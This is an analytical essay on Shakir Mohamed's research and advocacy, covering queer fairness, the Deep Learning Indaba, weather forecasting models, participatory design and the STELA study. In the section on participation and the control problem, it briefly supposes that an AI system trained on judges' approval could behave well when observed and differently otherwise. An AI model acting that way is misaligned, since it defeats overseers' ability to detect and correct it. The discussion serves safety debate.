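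Guessing people's sexual orientation or gender identity is no better. Researchers have built software that looks for this information in doctors' notes to improve care, but it could expose patients who never told their doctor. In 2017, researchers at Stanford used 35,326 facial images to build a program meant to tell whether someone was gay. Critics found serious flaws in it, but Tomasev and colleagues expect that later programs could become accurate, especially if they use records of people's online behaviour. In the keynote, Mohamed said that queer people don't out each other, and that a researcher whose first thought is to get more data goes against that.

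Tomasev and colleagues suggest methods that do without group labels. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Another method, distributionally robust optimisation, trains a model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. In simplified form, it chooses the model's settings θ to achieve

min over θ of max over g of (average error for group g)

where g ranges over the groups that might exist in the data. They would combine such methods with privacy protection, with explanations of how a system reaches its decisions, and with the involvement of queer people in design and research.

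These methods have limits, some of which Tomasev and colleagues point out. Individual fairness needs a measure of how similar people are, and that measure cannot include the missing trait. Robust optimisation may protect queer people along with everyone else, but the worst-served group could be people with unusual medical histories, and the developers would not know whether queer users had benefited. A related method relies on recorded traits that correlate with group membership, as American postcodes do with race. It cannot find queer people unless something in the data correlates with being queer, and a hostile government could use the same correlation to identify them.

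The four researchers nevertheless insist that no model can count as fair unless it explicitly accounts for LGBTQ+ people. Hardly any team could show it had met this standard using the tools the researchers describe. The work is still among the strongest connected with Mohamed's argument, because it identifies a precise technical problem that follows from a social fact, that people have good reasons to keep quiet about being LGBTQ+.

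### From Queer in AI to the Indaba

The idea goes back to *Queering Machine Learning* (2020), a talk Mohamed gave at a major machine learning conference to Queer in AI, a community of queer researchers. He arranged the field in four layers, with mathematical and scientific principles at the bottom, then prediction, then reasoning, and applications at the top. He pointed out that nearly all the questions in this scheme are about knowledge, and that the scheme leaves out the social, cultural and political values researchers bring with them.

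"To queer" a field, in Mohamed's usage, means drawing on experiences of desire, identity and relationships to show that concepts people take for granted may be the opposite of what they seem. As an example from the history of science, he said Darwin's *The Descent of Man* failed to recognise same-sex behaviour in animals because of Victorian values. He also complained that researchers were developing algorithmic fairness within "binaries of gender and race". He, Tomasev and colleagues developed that complaint into a research programme in their paper.

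Mohamed opened the talk by asking his listeners why they organised. Part of his answer was that people who truly belong to a group can criticise it, or make mistakes, and still belong. By the NAACL keynote, such groups had become his main practical answer to the harms he described. He named the Indaba, Data Science Africa, Black in AI, Queer in AI and Masakhane, which works on African languages, and said they had made global AI more global.

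Mohamed's interviewers did not always connect his technical work with his community work. On 23 March 2022, The Robot Brains Podcast released *Shakir Mohamed of DeepMind on the power of deep learning*, a 52-minute conversation with the robotics researcher Pieter Abbeel. The producers' summary lists Mohamed's short-term rain forecasts among his "professional accomplishments" and the Indaba under "personal work", although he had spent the previous year telling researchers not to separate the two.

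The Indaba had 988 in-person attendees in 2025, more than three times as many as in its first year, according to the Deep Learning Indaba's *DLI Impact Report 2025* (2026). The report also lists 47 countries with an IndabaX, the name for its local events. These figures are good evidence of a large community, but weaker evidence that Africans now have more influence over AI. Judging that would require knowing how many papers African institutions publish at the main conferences, or who owns the products.

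Money is a continuing difficulty. In the same report, the trustees ask readers to introduce them to people who could support the work over the long term. Google Research's *Google at Deep Learning Indaba 2026* (2026) lists Google Research and Google DeepMind as sponsors of the August 2026 gathering in Lagos, where Google researchers also led tutorials and workshops. The Indaba had chosen the theme "Sovereign Intelligence", by which it meant Africa's ability to build, steward and understand its own systems. Google's support doesn't make the Indaba less African, but some of the money and teaching came from what "Decolonial AI" would call a metropole.

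People at the gathering discussed this kind of dependence themselves. Nigatu, who helped to organise a workshop there, writes in *An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape* (2026) that efforts at sovereignty mainly target data but should also cover computing power, funding and policy. Participants in her workshop wanted African communities to benefit from AI through direct economic gains.

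## Social purpose, participation and AI safety, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Mohamed spoke at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Hawaii, and at Stanford. He called his subject at ICML "machine learning with social purpose", meaning research on the relations between machine learning, the planet and people. He still wanted researchers to study technology and society together, but he now spent much of his time on how to test systems and who should help design them.

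For AISTATS, Mohamed, in *Elevating our Evaluations*, proposed to start from purely technical tests, add the judgement of experts, and then assess fairness, social impact and participation. One technical test he recommended at ICML is generalised empirical likelihood, which looks for what a generative model leaves out. In its simplest form, the researcher gives each generated sample xᵢ a weight πᵢ and finds the weights closest to equal that satisfy

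Σ πᵢxᵢ = c, with every πᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ πᵢ = 1

where c is the average of the real data. If a model of daily weather generates too few storms, its stormy samples will need extra weight, and the researcher learns where the model falls short. The test cannot tell anyone whether the missing storms matter to a farmer or a port, which is why Mohamed wanted the other kinds of assessment as well.

### The sociotechnical stack

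At ICML Mohamed (2023) presented a "first draft" of a sociotechnical stack, borrowing the programmer's word for the layers of software that make up a working product. It has four layers:

- Research includes checking data for bias, measuring environmental costs and reporting a method's limitations.
- Deployment includes privacy tools, outside audits, watermarks, and red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses.
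- Governance includes ethics principles, technical standards, regulation and workers' rights.
- Community and cooperation includes citizens' juries, unions, protection for whistleblowers, and grassroots groups such as the Indaba.

If a hospital wants software to read X-rays, a researcher could check whether the training images came from machines as old as the hospital's. An outside auditor could test the software on the hospital's own patients, a regulator could decide who is liable for a missed tumour, and patients could say whether they want the software at all.

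The stack gives people with little power somewhere to start, which partly answers the Data Ethics Club's complaint that a product manager may control only a single button. It also includes data labellers, whose pay and contracts the tactics in "Decolonial AI" barely addressed. Mohamed puts their rights under governance, though he only calls them a continuing concern. The stack has no rule for resolving conflicts between layers, such as when the hospital's patients reject software that has passed its audit.

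Mohamed and his co-authors proposed decolonial work as a whole field in 2020, but at ICML he listed it as one of several research needs. He asked for more of it because it provides "public memory" and encourages rigour and humility. He also warned against technology becoming an instrument of colonialism, but did not set out the 2020 paper's three kinds of harm. He repeated the request for more decolonial work at Stanford, in nearly the same words, in *Responsibilities of the Pioneer* (Mohamed, 2023).

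### Forecasting rain, then the whole atmosphere

Weather was his main example in 2023. At ICML he began with forecasting rain over the next 90 minutes, which matters for flood warnings and emergency services. British radar maps rainfall every five minutes at a resolution of one kilometre. The standard method works out how the rain has been moving and projects that movement forward, so it is poor at predicting showers that suddenly form or die out. Earlier deep learning methods produced blurred forecasts, because when a shower might hit either of two towns, a faint smear over both can score better than a sharp shower over the wrong one.

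Mohamed and his colleagues used a generative model instead. Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues (2021), in *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar*, describe it with an equation much like the one behind his NAACL talk. In words, it is

P(next 90 min | last 20 min) = ∫ P(next 90 min | z, last 20 min) P(z | last 20 min) dz

Each value of the hidden quantity z gives one plausible future. A forecaster can generate 20 of them and count how many bring heavy rain to a particular valley. During training, one network learns to distinguish generated radar images from real ones, which discourages blur. Another does the same with sequences of images, which discourages rain that jumps about from one image to the next. A further penalty keeps the predicted rain close to where it actually fell.

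A common way to score such forecasts is the critical success index:

CSI = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

A forecast with 60 hits, 20 false alarms and 20 misses scores 0.6. The deep learning methods scored similarly on this measure, although by Mohamed's account the rival forecasts had blurred to an effective resolution of about eight kilometres after half an hour. Ravuri and colleagues therefore asked 56 forecasters at the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, to rank forecasts from three methods for 20 episodes of medium or heavy rain, without knowing which method had produced each one.

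Mohamed told the ICML audience that almost 90% of the meteorologists preferred the generative forecasts. That figure is a share of rankings, not of people. The forecasters ranked the generative method first 88% of the time for medium rain and 89% for heavy rain. This is still a large preference, and it is more credible because the forecasters weren't shown the methods' names. But they saw each forecast beside a map of the rain that actually fell, so they were judging resemblance after the event, which is easier than deciding whether to issue a flood warning. Some of the paper's authors also worked at the Met Office.

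His other example was GraphCast, a DeepMind model that forecasts global weather up to ten days ahead. He reported that it beat the leading operational system, run by the European weather centre ECMWF, on 90% of 1,380 targets, such as the temperature at a given height four days ahead. (The slides for Mohamed's *Machine Learning with Social Purpose* (2023) give 2,760 targets, but his later talks repeat the lower number.) GraphCast needed a minute on a single chip. He added that it did not replace physical simulation, which had helped produce the 40 years of data GraphCast learned from.

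AI weather forecasting has since advanced considerably. *YouTube Research* (2026), a page of personal notes, reports that DeepMind's GenCast beat ECMWF's ensemble forecast on 97.2% of 1,320 targets in 2024, and that DeepMind began a partnership with the US National Hurricane Center in June 2025.

### Who gains from a better forecast

Mohamed then told the ICML audience about forecasts that had hurt people. In north-east Brazil and Zimbabwe, better rainfall forecasts were supposed to help poor farmers, but bank managers used them to refuse credit to farmers who would otherwise have received it. In Peru, fishing companies that expected a weak season because of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, laid off workers sooner. At Stanford he dated the Peruvian case to 1997.

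These cases expose a gap in one of his own measures. To estimate the economic value of the rain forecasts, his team used a model in which a precaution costs C and an unprevented event costs L. Someone who wants to minimise expected costs should take the precaution when

p > C / L

where p is the probability of the event. For a bank, C might be the profit it gives up by refusing a loan, and L the money it loses if drought ruins the farmer. A better forecast helps the bank refuse the right loans, so the forecast becomes more valuable by this measure. The farmer's losses do not enter the calculation unless somebody puts them in. Mohamed wanted broader evaluation, and this would have been an excellent place to demonstrate it.

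He went too far in describing a pattern in which "better models lead to greater harm and vulnerability". Three cases show only that this can happen. His Stanford talk contains a large counterexample, since three-day forecasts of hurricane tracks are now more accurate than one-day forecasts were 40 years ago, and the extra warning helps people prepare. Some of the Peruvian workers might also have lost their jobs a little later without the forecast. None of the three cases required an inaccurate or biased model. The harm arose because banks and employers could act on the information and the people who depended on them could not. Public crop insurance or longer notice periods would probably have helped more than any change to the model.

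The accuracy gap is closer to a machine learning problem. Mohamed told the Stanford audience that average forecast accuracy is more than 25% higher in high-income countries than in low-income ones. His rain model could not close this gap because it needs the kind of radar network that covers 99% of Britain, and he admitted at ICML that it was "not a tool for the majority world". GraphCast is more promising because a weather service in Malawi could run it without a supercomputer, although a model cannot fully make up for a lack of weather stations.

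His talks do not make clear whether GraphCast narrowed the gap. The scorecards he showed compare the northern and southern hemispheres, but the southern hemisphere includes both wealthy Australia and low-income Malawi. Results by national income would have been much more informative.

### What counts as participation

At ICML, Mohamed defined participation as including people in the design of a system and being open to changing "what we work on, and how we work" in response. He considers the experience of vulnerable people a form of expertise. His definition excludes using people as raters or annotators, so it does not cover the common practice of improving chatbots by paying people to choose the better of two answers.

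The Met Office rankings fail this test because the forecasters were rating finished forecasts, even though Mohamed described the rankings in the same keynote as "expert participation". Other parts of the project come closer. Met Office staff helped write the paper, the chief forecaster picked a difficult Scottish storm as a test case, and the team concentrated on heavy rain because operational forecasters cared about it. But these were professionals at a national institution, and the people whose houses flood had no comparable role.

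At Stanford, Mohamed gave Dramatron as a good example of a people-centred approach. This scriptwriting tool uses a language model to turn a one-sentence story summary into a title, characters, plot, locations and dialogue, which the writer can edit or regenerate at each step. Theatre and film professionals wrote scripts with it, and some later staged theirs. One participant thought a script needed only a little editing before going to Netflix. Another called much of the content "misogynistic and patriarchal", and some decided the tool was not for them.

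Mohamed says, plausibly, that the designers could not have reached these insights alone. But by his definition, what matters is what they changed as a result, and he gives no example. The Dramatron paper's subtitle, "Evaluation by Industry Professionals", sounds more like expert rating than shared design. The artists could decline to use Dramatron, but that is a much smaller power than deciding whether anyone should build it.

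Mohamed's better example is the screenwriters who had set out demands about how they would work with AI. He was probably thinking of Hollywood, where writers had just won limits on studios' use of AI after a long strike. He used their case to argue against technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along a fixed path whatever people do. But the writers' influence came from their ability to stop working rather than from an invitation to a laboratory's workshop.

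In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac, Mohamed and colleagues distinguish participation that improves a system's performance, participation that improves how designers work, and "collective exploration", in which a community sets the agenda and can reject the whole project. They find the last kind rare in AI. They include data labelling in the first kind, so Mohamed's definition a year later was stricter. His definition is more useful in public debate, because a company cannot satisfy it just by hiring more labellers.

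Birhane and colleagues also warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation consults people badly, or only to justify a decision it has already made. Their example is British rule in Africa in the 1920s, when colonial officials governed through local chiefs and so gave their power an appearance of consent. This is one of the most useful colonial comparisons in Mohamed's work because it applies to participation, a remedy he recommends.

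Two language projects show why ownership matters. More than 400 people from over 20 countries worked on machine translation through Masakhane, the African language group Mohamed had praised in 2021. They chose their own roles, voted on meeting agendas and produced tests for translation from English into 39 African languages. Birhane and colleagues admire the project but note that companies could still take the results and keep the profits. In New Zealand, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018, then refused to give companies the recordings. They withheld the data to protect their self-ownership, whereas Mohamed had recommended open data for that purpose in his 2018 essay.

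The paper ends with questions for anyone planning a participatory project. Can participants question whether the product should exist? What will they own? Can they refuse without harming themselves or their communities? A company that answered these honestly would find token consultation hard to defend. But even good answers would not give it a democratic mandate. Birhane and colleagues insist that consultations run by private organisations cannot replace elected government and law.

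### Participation and the control problem

Mohamed told the ICML audience that work on AI safety is incomplete unless it includes "the people who are meant to be kept safe". This is persuasive for many everyday harms. The developers of a health chatbot might test it thoroughly for dangerous drug advice and never consider that a teenager's parents could read her questions about contraception on a shared phone. Teenagers would probably raise this problem if they were consulted.

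Mohamed said that "nothing in our field is inevitable", and he wanted researchers to reclaim their agency. He mentioned a "source of extreme risk" only when listing ways people see AI, along with a science and an investment, and did not say how likely he thought such a risk was.

A researcher worried about loss of control, meaning AI systems that pursue their own aims and that people can no longer correct, could accept all this and still think it misses the main problem. Even if citizens' juries in every country agreed on exactly how an AI system should behave, its developers would still have to build a system that behaved that way, including in situations nobody had tested. Training rewards behaviour that looks right to whoever is judging it. A system might therefore learn to behave well when observed and differently otherwise, and a more diverse panel of judges would see the same good behaviour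 as a narrow one. Mohamed describes participation as an ongoing process, but people can only keep improving a system they can still change. Although disaster isn't inevitable, somebody still has to find out how to prevent it.

Mohamed does not address this argument in his 2023 talks. A paper he co-wrote, *STELA* (2024), comes closest to answering it. In it, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues separate the question of how to put values into an AI system from the question of whose values to use. They say that most research has dealt with the first question, and they set out to work on the second. This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves the technical problem to other people.

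Their study involved 44 people in the United States, in separate groups of women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. The participants rated sample chatbot conversations and then discussed them in online focus groups. In one conversation, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years in industry meant they no longer counted as underprivileged and could not get a scholarship. A participant objected that such an answer could discourage someone from further study. The researchers turned comments like this into 38 rules and compared them with rules that developers had written for three AI models. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the participants' rules, compared with 4% of the rules for DeepMind's Sparrow and none of those for the other two models.

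Existential risk appeared only in the rules for Anthropic's Claude. Its absence from the community rules does not show that participants didn't care about it, because the researchers had chosen conversations about toxic or hateful speech, where extinction was unlikely to come up. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that their method was not "fully participatory", since participants neither talked to the chatbot themselves nor proposed rules. They leave open whether community rules reduce harm more than developers' rules do, and they accept that experts may sometimes need to overrule the public, for instance when a popular rule conflicts with human rights.

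Mohamed's work contains the parts of a better answer, although he does not put them together. If participants can question whether a product should exist, they can also refuse to let anyone build a system that nobody knows how to control. Refusal would not solve the technical problem, but it could give those working on it more time. It would have to bind every developer, including those who had never consulted anybody, so it would need the force of law. This is consistent with Birhane and colleagues' argument that some decisions belong to democratic institutions.

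### From December 2023 onwards

Mohamed gave another keynote that December, *Generative Science* (2023), at a Cambridge summit on AI for science. He repeated the Peruvian case and the accuracy gap, but the word "decolonial" does not appear in the text. He also said that language models "don't do reasoning right now" and that science was still fundamentally human work. The claim about reasoning is out of date, since language models now reason through very hard scientific and mathematical problems. He had allowed for this with "right now", and he asked his listeners how they expected the work of science to change.

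This is the most recent talk listed on Mohamed's website, but the page's footer is dated 2023, so the list is probably incomplete. STELA is the clearest later evidence of his interests, but its focus groups finished in March 2023, before the ICML keynote. There is too little evidence here to tell whether he changed his mind after 2023.

By his own account, Mohamed served on the oversight board of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British data and AI research body, from 2023 to 2025, and on the Royal Society's diversity committee from 2020 to 2025. These posts gave him access to people who shape policy, but they do not show what he advised or whether anyone followed his advice. His reading recommendations are a little more informative. At ICML he pointed researchers to guidelines on AI and shared prosperity from the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group whose work on the subject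 he had joined in 2020. At Stanford he recommended the Ada Lovelace Institute's review of how public services use large AI models.
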